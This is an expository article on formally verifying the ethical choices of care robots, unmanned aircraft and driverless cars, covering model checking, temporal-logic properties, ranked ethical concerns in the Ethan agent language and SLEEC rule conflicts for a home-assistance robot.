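# Formal verification of ethical behaviour in healthcare robots and driverless cars

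## What formal verification can show about a robot's ethics

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers use it to check the safety and reliability of hardware, software and robots. In the mid-2010s researchers began to apply it to ethical requirements too, for example that a machine must respect a person's refusal, or may damage property only to avoid injuring someone. They first studied unmanned aircraft, and later driverless cars and care robots, which assist ill, disabled or elderly people in homes and hospitals.

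Healthcare robots and driverless cars both face ethical choices in ordinary use. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. A rule based on the duty of care requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes if it detects the person lying on the floor. The person may not want that, so an exception protects their autonomy by forbidding the robot to call during those four minutes without their assent.

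In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every stakeholder group put autonomy above care when a resident refused to attend a therapy session after a robot's reminder. But all the groups except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. Missing a therapy session usually does much less harm than leaving a fracture untreated, so the same agreement probably would not extend to a fall.

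The car case comes from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), for which Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in view. The passenger will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed. Should it cross the line? The experts differed on how much weight traffic law carries in general. Several treated compliance as a strict moral baseline, while others saw traffic laws as guidelines that safety or fairness can override. The law also varies from place to place. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) paraphrases the UK Highway Code as letting drivers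 cross a solid double white line in a few circumstances, including to overtake a bicycle safely.

To prove that a healthcare robot or driverless car acts ethically, someone must first write down what that requires in a given situation, precisely enough for a program to check. The proof then covers only those written requirements.

### A model, a property and a counterexample

A requirement starts as a sentence in ordinary language and is translated into a logical formula, called a *property*. The *model* is a mathematical description of the system, made up of the states it can be in and the moves it can make between them. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe two ways to verify that a system satisfies a property. In deductive verification, one writes a logical formula ψ that describes the system and proves that ψ implies the property φ. In *model checking*, a program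 explores every possible execution of a model M and tests whether φ holds in all of them (written M ⊨ φ). Model checking is more popular, partly because it usually runs automatically.

A toy version of the care robot, with four states, is enough to show the procedure.

| State | Facts true in it | States that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | none | Patrol, Ask |
| Ask | *fallen* | Call, Wait |
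| Call | *fallen*, *agreed*, *calling* | Patrol |
| Wait | *fallen* | Wait, Patrol |

In Ask, the robot asks the fallen user whether to call for help. If the user agrees, the model moves to Call. Otherwise it moves to Wait. From Wait it can return to Patrol, because the user may get up unaided. A run is any endless path through the table, such as Patrol, Ask, Call, Patrol, Patrol and so on.

Properties of runs need a language that can express time. *Temporal logic* adds operators for this to ordinary logic: G φ means that φ holds now and at every later moment, and F φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment. The requirement "the robot never calls for help without the user's agreement" becomes

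G(*calling* → *agreed*).

The checker lists every state that a run can reach, finds *calling* in only one of them, and finds *agreed* there as well. The property therefore holds in every run, however long. Now take the requirement "whenever the user has fallen, the robot eventually calls for help":

G(*fallen* → F *calling*).

This one fails because in the run Patrol, Ask, Wait, Wait, Wait, repeating forever, the user has fallen and no call follows. The checker returns such a run to the engineer as a *counterexample*.

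How the engineer should respond depends on facts that the model leaves out. If the user is lucid and has said no, the run correctly follows the exception for autonomy, and the property was too strong. If the user is unconscious, the robot is standing by while an injured person lies on the floor. The toy model has one state for both situations. Calinescu and colleagues found the same flaw in their own rule. An unresponsive person cannot assent, so the rule left no way for the robot to call for help on that person's behalf. They rewrote the exception to cover only a responsive person who does not assent. The robot then needs a new capability to check whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether they answer.

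Repairing the toy model takes a fifth state, Rescue, which follows Ask when the user is silent and leads back to Patrol. The facts *fallen*, *silent* and *calling* are true in Rescue, and Wait gains the fact *refused*. The property G(*silent* → F *calling*) now holds, but G(*calling* → *agreed*), which held before, fails because the robot calls without agreement in the run Patrol, Ask, Rescue. The designers have to settle for the weaker G(*calling* → ¬*refused*), which means that the robot never calls against a refusal. The model still does not include a user who refuses and later loses consciousness, so no result about the model covers her case.

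Counterexamples can also expose faults in a design when the requirement is sound. Calinescu and colleagues checked a candidate design in which the engineers had inadvertently let the robot put its current task before an emergency. In the counterexample the checker returned, the robot tells the user about the meal at meal time and goes to fetch ingredients, and the user falls. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients, and two more before the user assents and the robot calls. The total of five minutes exceeds the limit of four.

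### Safety, law and ethics

Logicians use "safety" in a special sense. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a safety property as one by which "something bad never happens" and a liveness property as one by which something good eventually happens. The rule "never call against a refusal" is therefore a safety property, although it protects the user's autonomy and may well increase her risk of physical harm.

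In the everyday sense, a safety constraint guards against injury or damage. A legal constraint comes from a statute, a regulation or a court. An ethical constraint protects something people value, such as autonomy, privacy or fairness, whether or not any law requires it. One action can fall under all three. Leaving a wide gap when passing a cyclist prevents injury, may be required by the traffic code, and shows regard for someone more exposed than the car's passenger. The constraints can also conflict. A car that crosses an empty lane to leave that gap may be acting safely and considerately while breaking the law, and a robot that obeys a person's refusal respects their autonomy but leaves them less safe.

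A model checker treats all these constraints as formulas, but the differences between them matter when a formula fails or two of them conflict, because different people have the authority to change them. An engineer can revise a safety margin after studying the hazards but cannot revise a statute. No single party has authority over ethical constraints. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) suggest that they could come from regulators and standards bodies, from designers who build in codes stricter than the regulations, or from users with preferences of their own. They note that the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, identifies the issues a designer should consider but does not prescribe the ethical requirements.

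### When the designers decide and when the machine decides

When the user refuses, the care robot above follows a rule. Its designers weighed autonomy against care in advance, so the program does not. The philosopher James Moor called such a machine an *implicit* ethical agent. An *explicit* ethical agent reasons about right and wrong when it makes decisions, for instance by using a ranking of ethical concerns to choose the least bad action available. Moor also described *ethical impact agents*, which do little reasoning but have ethical effects, as a fitness tracker does when it improves its wearer's health, and *full moral agents*, which decide their own criteria of right and wrong. Most experts hold that no existing machine is a full moral agent.

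Designers use explicit agents because a robot in a changing environment will meet situations that they could not judge beforehand. Dennis and Fisher argue that since such a system is not a full moral agent, whoever develops or deploys it remains responsible for its reasoning and needs some way to verify that reasoning. Verifying an implicit agent means checking whether the controller obeys the constraints, while verifying an explicit agent also requires checking whether its comparison between actions gives the right result.

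### Why nobody can prove that a machine "always does the right thing"

Ideally, one would prove that an explicit agent always makes the ethical choice. A checker can test this only if someone specifies the right choice for every situation in the model, and people disagree about some situations. The standard example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Even small changes in how such cases are presented alter people's judgements. More computing power would not help, because without an agreed answer there is no formula to check. The same problem arises in less dramatic cases, such as when a lucid person on the floor refuses help.

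One response is to ask the stakeholders for their values, explicitly encode those values and their order of priority, and have the stakeholders sign off the result. The system would then be correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher reject this because of a fault in their own work. They had modelled a smart home that could turn on its lights and attempt an evacuation, and gave it the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The principle requires, among other conditions, that the overall balance of consequences be positive and that no bad consequence be the means to a good one.

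The model gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, to represent the use of resources. If a fire breaks out at night, turning on the lights and evacuating has a positive total value, 10 − 1 = 9. The program then tests for causes by assuming a fact is false and working out what would change. If the lights are off, people cannot see to leave, so they are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a cause of the good outcome, and because it has a negative value, the principle forbids it as a means. Evacuating in the dark achieves nothing because nobody can see the way out, so the program did not evacuate the house.

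Each entry in that model looks harmless, and a resident could easily have approved them all. The researchers who built the original system could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer one of the steps that lead to safety.

Two kinds of property can be formalised in place of "always does the right thing". An *implementation property* states that the program carries out its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the least unethical option by that theory's standard. For example, one robot ranked its tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, and the checker confirmed that it chose a task in breach of the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second. A *scenario property* states that the chosen rules give the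 right answer in a specified situation. One such property, for a smart home, was that the system evacuates the house whenever there is a fire, by day or night and whatever else is true. Another, for an unmanned aircraft with a ranked list of ethical concerns, was that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

The smart home example shows why both are necessary, since its program correctly applied the principle of double effect and still left people in a burning building.

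Dennis and Fisher relate implementation and scenario properties to the older engineering distinction between verification and validation. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* checks whether those requirements are the ones people want. Checking implementation properties is verification. Checking scenario properties uses verification tools for part of validation, and it depends on people agreeing about what should happen in the scenario. Hardly anyone disputes that a house on fire should evacuate its residents, or that a robot should call for help for someone unconscious. But experts do not share a view of the law's authority that would settle whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. In such contested cases, one can prove only that the machine follows a ranking somebody chose.

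### The decision-maker and the controls beneath it

Checking such properties is much easier when one identifiable part of the machine makes the ethical choices. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered architecture common to many robots and vehicles. An *agent* at the top makes the high-level choices, such as whether to overtake. A control layer below it turns these choices into continuous adjustments of speed and steering. The bottom layer is the hardware, including sensors and motors. The paper assigns formal verification to the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation to the control layer, and tests in real environments to the hardware.

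The division works because the agent has far fewer possible states than the control layer. Speeds and positions vary continuously, so the control layer has an enormous, possibly infinite, number of states. The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It receives yes-or-no facts, such as whether the distance to the cyclist has fallen below a threshold, and a checker can explore the combinations of these facts.

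Researchers often write the top layer as a *BDI agent*, a program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are entries in the program's memory about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans that connect them. For example, a care robot's plan might be to call emergency support and add the belief "help called" if the goal is to get help for the user and the beliefs include "user on floor" and "user agrees". Because the program represents these reasons explicitly, a property can refer to why it acts as well as to what it does. The model checker of Fisher, Dennis and Webster runs the agent program itself through all its possible executions, so nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from the real code.

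Formal verification can prove properties of a robot's choices, but not of their outcomes. For the car, one might prove that the agent never chooses to overtake while it believes the opposite lane is occupied. If the camera misses a motorcyclist, the property still holds, but the car may hit the rider. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit for two reasons. Nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what will happen in it. People also judge one another in a similar way, regarding someone as having acted safely if she considered all the information she had and competently chose the safest option she could see. However, an approver also needs to know how well the robot perceives its surroundings, just as a driving test examines eyesight as well as judgement.

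BDI is one of several architectures. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also lists behaviour trees and state machines, and it describes a general trade-off between symbolic programs, which are easier to inspect and verify, and machine-learning components, which typically scale better. Many machines contain both. Charisi and colleagues consider full formal verification of a complete, complex system unrealistic because of its learned components and its size, but they think engineers can still prove properties of its core parts in particular circumstances.

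## The method first built for unmanned aircraft

Research on verifying machine ethics grew out of a regulatory problem in aviation. The manufacturer of a piloted aircraft must show the aircraft is safe but can assume a qualified crew will fly it. When software replaces the crew, the manufacturer must also show that the software decides as a competent pilot would. UK pilots follow the Rules of the Air, a statutory document of about 15,000 words. A group centred on the University of Liverpool began by checking whether a program would obey some of these rules. Members of the group later gave such a program a way to choose when every option was bad.

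### Checking a program against the Rules of the Air

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), selected three rules. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. An aircraft may not taxi without permission. The researchers wanted rules that could conflict, as the first two do when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome.

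They built the controller twice. For the simpler version they used Promela, a language for describing processes that exchange messages, and its model checker SPIN. One process makes the decisions, and others stand in for the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control. The model contains no positions or speeds. The sensor process just reports an approaching aircraft at arbitrary moments, and SPIN explores every pattern of reports. The head-on rule becomes

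G(*approaching* → *direction right*).

The researchers wrote the formula for the aerodrome rule so that it forbade right turns only when nothing was approaching, which settled the conflict between the two rules before the checker ran.

The other version is a BDI agent with 44 plans, written in Gwendolen, an agent language designed for verification. To check it they used tools that now form the MCAPL framework (short for Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). One part of MCAPL is a toolkit for running agent languages in Java. The other is AJPF, a model checker based on NASA's Java PathFinder. AJPF executes the agent program itself. Wherever the surroundings could send the agent different information, AJPF tries each possibility and checks the property at every state it reaches. Its properties can refer to the agent's beliefs, so with B for "the agent believes", the head-on rule becomes

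G(B *approaching* → B *direction right*).

Both controllers satisfied all three rules. SPIN needed milliseconds for a rule, while AJPF needed minutes or hours.

Webster and colleagues then deliberately introduced a typical programming mistake by removing the priority the agent gives to avoiding a collision over following its route. The aircraft began to turn right to avoid the intruder and then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

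The researchers also considered a case in which a good pilot would break the rule. Suppose the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turns right, both move to the same side. They added plans that make the unmanned aircraft turn left then, and replaced the head-on formula with three. These require the agent to turn right if it believes the other aircraft intends to go right, left if it believes the other intends to go left, and right if it does not know.

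Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), extended the list to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about *airmanship*, the unwritten good practice of pilots, such as checking the fuel level before taxiing or planning a new route when airspace closes.

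Some of the formulas require much less than the rules behind them. Three rules on avoiding collisions, including the commander's duty to take "all possible measures", share one formula:

G(B *intruder* → F B *emergency avoid*).

The formula means that if the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually believes it has switched to its emergency-avoidance phase, with no deadline for the switch. A route planner produces the turn itself, and the researchers assumed that the planner, sensors and flight controls would work correctly. Under those assumptions, the agent can contribute only the switch, so the formula is a fair test of the agent, although it establishes little about how the aircraft behaves.

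### Flight simulation beside the proof

Webster and colleagues built a second environment model with headings, speeds and positions, because a model without distances cannot express the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures. They also applied this rule to other aircraft. In the model, an intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft, whose sensor detects it at 20,000 feet. The agent orders a right turn and resumes its course once the intruder is out of range.

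In this model the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet. In a detailed flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet of each other. The researchers traced part of the difference to the turns, which were instantaneous in the model and gradual in the simulator. When they gave the model the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, its minimum separation fell to 929 feet. They then used AJPF to confirm that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

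The corrected model still overstated the separation by 109 feet in the one case the researchers compared with the simulator, so a result only slightly above 500 feet would be doubtful. The check also covered only one head-on approach at constant altitude. Adding physical detail can even make a check less general. If no intruder in the detailed model triggers the sensor, the checker never explores the agent's response to one, whereas with the simpler model it tries both "intruder" and "no intruder" every time. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several environment models with different levels of detail.

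The checker also found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. One property required the agent to delete each belief about its fuel level eventually, since an old reading left in memory could lead it to approve a route it had too little fuel to fly. AJPF reported a violation in less than six minutes, after exploring 28 states. The agent requested a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted a reading at only two of them. The simulated aircraft had always carried enough fuel, so the mistake had never affected a flight. The researchers added the missing deletion and reran the check, which passed after exploring 365 states in just under two hours.

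### Ranking ethical concerns

A programmer can write an exception for an oncoming aircraft that drops its wing, but not for every emergency. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed a general way to choose a plan when the prepared ones fail. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues had earlier designed an ethical governor for military drones, which blocks any plan it classifies as unethical. In an emergency, every plan may be unethical to some degree, so a governor that can only block plans could leave the aircraft with none. Dennis and colleagues instead let the agent violate an ethical concern when it has no better choice.

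They start from four general concerns. From the most serious to the least, these are harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. Such concerns have to be made concrete, because the same movement can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Moving ten metres to the left may hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air. The designers therefore write a separate ranking for each *context*, which in the prototype is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. Each entry has the form

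E(*c*, φ, *i*),

where *c* is the context, φ is an outcome that would violate a concern in that context, and *i* is a whole number from 1 upwards. A higher number means a more serious violation. The full set of entries is the agent's ethical policy.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher restate an ethical policy as a finite set of principles under a total order that allows ties, so every pair of principles can be compared. This requirement is easy to meet if the aircraft is always in exactly one known context, as the prototype assumes, but overlapping contexts can violate it. Suppose one context ranks φ₂ above φ₁, another ranks φ₃ above φ₁, and the aircraft is in both. Neither ranking orders φ₂ and φ₃, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates one and a plan that violates the other. For contexts that the designers did not foresee, Dennis and colleagues suggest as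 future work that a separate program representing the context could identify for the agent which outcomes would violate its general concerns there.

### Comparing two plans

Each emergency plan comes with a list of the concerns it risks violating. To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank on either list and counts the violations at that rank. The plan with fewer is more ethical. If the counts are equal, the agent moves down to the next rank and counts again. Two plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical. One extra violation at rank 4 therefore outweighs any number of violations at rank 3 or below.

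The printed definition has a slip in its first condition, which should make plan 1 more ethical than plan 2 when the worst concern that plan 2 violates outranks every concern that plan 1 violates. As printed, the condition refers to plan 2's concerns in both places, so a concern would have to outrank itself. Changing the second reference to plan 1's concerns gives the rule above, which produces the choice that the paper reports in each of its three scenarios.

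The slides for a 2021 talk by Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, give a slightly different rule. It ignores the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst that remain. If those are equally bad, the plan with fewer violations overall is better. The two rules agree on the three aircraft scenarios but can disagree in other cases. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Plan A is better under the 2013 rule, because the plans tie at rank 4 and only B has a violation at rank 3, but plan B is better under the 2021 rule, because it has two violations and A has three. A proof that an agent "always picks the least unethical plan" is therefore incomplete unless it states which rule defines "least unethical".

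Both rules leave out how badly a plan violates a concern and how likely the violation is, so a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person counts the same as a near certainty. This keeps the comparison simple enough to check exhaustively, but it could produce poor choices if a planner listed every remote risk.

### What happens when the normal plans run out

Dennis and colleagues built the method into Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. The agent's normal plans involve no ethical comparison. The researchers assume these plans are ethical by default and already verified against the Rules of the Air.

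When an Ethan agent has a goal, it looks for a normal plan that fits its current beliefs, carries it out and records that it has used it. It will not use the same plan twice for the same goal. If the goal remains unmet and no untried plan fits, the agent sends the goal to an external planner, together with the ethical concerns that apply in the current context. The planner returns new plans, each marked with the concerns it might violate. The agent adds them to its library and tries the most ethical first, then the next if that fails.

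The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues could have sent it the whole policy and asked for the best plan, but they preferred to keep the policy private. Their design also makes verification easier. Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that exceptional circumstances may call for techniques such as planning or learning, which are hard to verify. In Ethan, these techniques only propose options. The choice is made by a small program that a checker can explore.

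### A brake failure and a forced landing

The scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The unmanned aircraft's route is no longer valid, so the agent requests new routes from the planner, which returns three.

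| Route | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft; collision with airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft; collision with people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 |

Going straight on is the only route with a violation at rank 4, so it is worse than both turns. Of the two turns, only the right one has a violation at rank 3, so the agent turns left. Other ways of comparing the routes would have given odd results. Counting violations would have sent the aircraft into the manned aircraft, because going straight on violates the fewest concerns. Adding up the ranks gives 3 for the left turn and 4 for each of the other routes, which makes hitting a person exactly as bad as hitting a manned aircraft.

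The paper's code listing for this scenario numbers the ranks in reverse, from 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft down to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. If the agent used those numbers with the stated ordering, it would go straight on, and turning left would be its last choice. The listing for another scenario matches the text, so this one is probably a misprint or a leftover from an earlier convention. But a designer could easily make the same mistake in a real policy, and the plan ordering would not detect it.

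The ranking also departs from the general policy, which treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. Here, damage to the runway lights is ranked as worse than damage to the aircraft. Swapping the two would not change the decision, since the left turn risks both and nothing worse. The paper gives no reason for the change, though there may be a good one, such as the danger that broken runway lights pose to other flights. Dennis and Fisher (2018) raise a related question about how to divide up concerns, noting that Ethan treats collisions with people and with aircraft separately even though both are plainly about safety.

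In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner gives three options, which are a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. Landing among people risks a violation at rank 5, the highest, so the agent rejects that plan. The other two plans both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4, but the field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

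### Which choices the checker explored

Dennis and colleagues used a scenario with an erratic intruder aircraft for the verification. The intruder approaches head-on, and the agent turns right as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no normal plans left, and the planner provides three more.

- Turning left breaks the rule on turning right (rank 2).
- Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).
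- An emergency landing breaks the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (rank 3) and with an aircraft (rank 4).

AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. It checked four properties, one for each concern. The property for the most serious concern was

G(B *concern*(aircraft) → B *others violate*({aircraft})).

In words, the agent may choose a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it has not yet tried also risks hitting one. The other three properties have the same form, with longer lists of risks. For example, the agent may choose a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground only if every untried plan risks hitting either those or an aircraft. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

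These properties would catch a reversed ranking, because they list the concerns by name instead of using the program's ranks. With the ranks reversed, the agent would return to base before trying a left turn. The left turn carries no risk of hitting an aircraft, so the property above would fail.

But the four properties do not capture the whole ordering. Suppose the left turn has failed, and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. This is the wrong choice, since both plans risk hitting an aircraft and only the landing adds further violations. Yet all four properties hold, because the untried plan also contains a violation of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that additional, similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

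Dennis's talk describes three ways to set up such checks, each testing something different. In one, the plans have no names or fixed content, and the checker tries every combination of violated concerns. This tests an implementation property, namely whether the program compares plans correctly whatever the planner sends. In another, the intruder check, the plans and their consequences stay fixed but any plan may fail. This tests whether the agent keeps choosing correctly as it uses up its options.

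The remaining check concerns an emergency landing. The plans and their consequences are again fixed, so that landing on a road, for example, always damages infrastructure. But each plan may or may not be available, so the checker goes through the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* plans. The researchers used this check to confirm the scenario property that the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available. The result depends on the policy's content. If a designer ranked damage to infrastructure too low, the agent might choose the road over an empty field. This check would then fail, although the check with unnamed plans would still pass because the agent would be following its policy correctly.

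The method had technical weaknesses at this stage. To express the properties, Dennis and colleagues had to make the agent store extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and which concerns those plans violated. They considered this undesirable because additions made only for the checker can affect how the program runs. They also did not establish how well the method scales. Their search was very small, with 54 states covering three plans in one emergency.

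### What the proof establishes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, the journal version of the work, state that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs". This means that the agent considers the applicable plans in its library that it has not yet tried, and picks one that no other ranks above under the plan ordering. It compares plans using the ranks in its policy and the concerns that the planner attached to each plan. Validation must establish whether the ranks are right, and the accuracy of the agent's other beliefs depends on its sensors.

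The proof does not rule out mistakes by the planner. In the brake failure, suppose the planner does not detect the person on the right of the runway. It then marks the right turn only with damage to the aircraft, at rank 1, and the agent chooses it over the left turn, which has violations at ranks 1 and 2. The aircraft may hit the person even though the agent has chosen the least unethical plan on its list, as proved. The agent may also cause avoidable harm if the planner omits a harmless fourth route. Dennis and colleagues did not test how often a planner would make such mistakes. They wrote the plans and their lists of concerns by hand for each scenario instead of using a general planner.

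## Writing and checking ethical rules for a care robot

Designers of care robots have no equivalent of the Rules of the Air, which researchers could use as a starting point for verifying unmanned aircraft. Calinescu and colleagues list the texts that apply to their home-assistance robot, the ALMI project's prototype. These include UNESCO and OECD principles on AI, technical standards, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and guidance from British bodies such as the Care Quality Commission. The texts promote dignity, transparency and privacy, but they are too general to determine how long a robot should wait beside someone who has fallen and refuses help.

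The values also conflict in routine care. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). They marked each clause with the principles it serves and those it sacrifices. In one rule, a patient wants the door closed for privacy during exercise, but the room is too warm. The robot asks permission to keep the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session. The researchers marked this response as serving privacy, autonomy and protection from harm at the expense of the exercise. Under another rule, the robot refuses patients food between meals and explains why, unless their glucose is low. The researchers marked the refusal as a loss of dignity and autonomy.

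The person whose consent matters may also not always be able to give it. The ALMI team chose its robot's tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Someone with a cognitive impairment may understand a question in the morning but not in the evening. A refusal from a person who understands the risk deserves more weight than one from someone who is confused, but a speech recogniser may output the same word in both cases.

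### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu et al. and De Sanctis et al. both use a procedure that Beverley Townsend of York Law School and others published in 2022. It produces *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express.

The developers first list what the robot can sense and do, because these capabilities determine which norms matter. A camera that recognises residents raises privacy questions. A robot that can detect a fall has a duty to get help, so it also needs a way to contact someone. The participants then choose the principles that apply, such as autonomy and protection from harm, and find an observable stand-in, or *proxy*, for each. In ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. Finally, the participants consider the purpose of each capability in light of these proxies,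 and write rules for when the robot must or must not use it.

At any of these steps, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, the researchers working on the ALMI robot first considered whether a mealtime reminder might interrupt something, and only then gave the robot the ability to check whether a user is busy.

Calinescu and colleagues recommend that ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users all take part, but they give none of them the final word. De Sanctis and colleagues have the participants refine the rules until every conflict is resolved and the set is stable, which assumes that they can agree. If they cannot, Calinescu and colleagues accept cancelling the robot as a proper outcome, and list methods for negotiating an agreed order of values as an open problem. In practice, the decision may well fall to whoever builds or pays for the robot.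 This could change the rules, since the groups in the elder-care study disagreed about persuasion and it was the residents who did not want it.

### What a rule means

The three ALMI rules below cover mealtimes, fires and falls.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | *MealTime* | *InformUser* within 10 minutes | *userOccupied*: *RemindLater* instead |
| R2 | *SmokeDetectorAlarm* | *CallEmergencySupport* within 2 minutes | |
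| R3 | *HumanOnFloor* | *CallEmergencySupport* within 4 minutes | not *humanAssents*: no *CallEmergencySupport* for 4 minutes |

Names that start with a capital letter are *events*, which happen at a moment, and names that start with a small letter are *measures*, which are values the robot can look up, such as whether the user assents. The "unless" part is a *defeater*, which cancels the default response and may replace it with another. A rule can also have an "otherwise" part, a fallback for when the robot misses a deadline. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, designed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to alternatives such as nested if-then-else statements.

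The rules are easy to read, but their exact meaning depends on two conventions that a lawyer or nurse could easily miss. First, Getir Yaman and colleagues have the robot read its measures immediately after the trigger and then keep to the response those readings select. In R3, the robot therefore checks for assent only once, when it detects the fall. The language assumes that the answer is available at once, which is more realistic for a temperature reading than for a conversation with someone who has just fallen.

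The other convention concerns rules with several defeaters. Getir Yaman and colleagues give priority to the last defeater whose condition is true. De Sanctis and colleagues also give later defeaters priority, but their code applies a defeater only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true. Their mealtime rule shows the difference. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If the patient is asleep, it gently wakes them, unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, it alerts the nurse.

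Suppose the patient is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia. Under the first convention, the robot alerts the nurse. Under the second, the condition "asleep" is false, so the robot never reaches the later exceptions and only reminds the patient to eat. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this nesting for a training rule so that the robot encourages a patient before escalating. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. But people who approve a rule under one convention have not approved the robot's behaviour under the other.

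### The refusal and the smoke alarm

R2 and R3 can contradict each other. Suppose the user falls and does not agree to a call, and then the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires the robot to call for help, but R3 forbids it.

Calinescu and colleagues report this conflict, but their figures are inconsistent. Their table of rules bans the call for four minutes, while their text describes a ban of three minutes and says the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. The actual limit is easy to work out. Let the fall happen at minute 0, the ban last until minute *b*, and the alarm sound at minute *s*. The robot must call by minute *s* + 2, so it has no permitted moment to do so if

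*s* + 2 ≤ *b*.

The rules conflict if the alarm sounds up to two minutes after the fall with a four-minute ban, or up to one minute after it with a three-minute ban. If the alarm sounds later but before the ban ends, the robot can obey both rules by waiting.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute. The table shows when the robot may call under each version.

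| Alarm sounds | R2 deadline | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 before the fall, no call made yet | 0:30 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0:30 after | 2:30 | impossible | impossible | from 1:00 |
| 1:30 after | 3:30 | impossible | from 3:00 | at once |
| 2:30 after | 4:30 | from 4:00 | from 3:00 | at once |

The one-minute ban removes the conflict whenever the fall comes first, but the conflict in the top row remains. If the robot lets more than a minute pass after the alarm without calling, and then sees the user fall and refuse help, it cannot obey both rules. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict.

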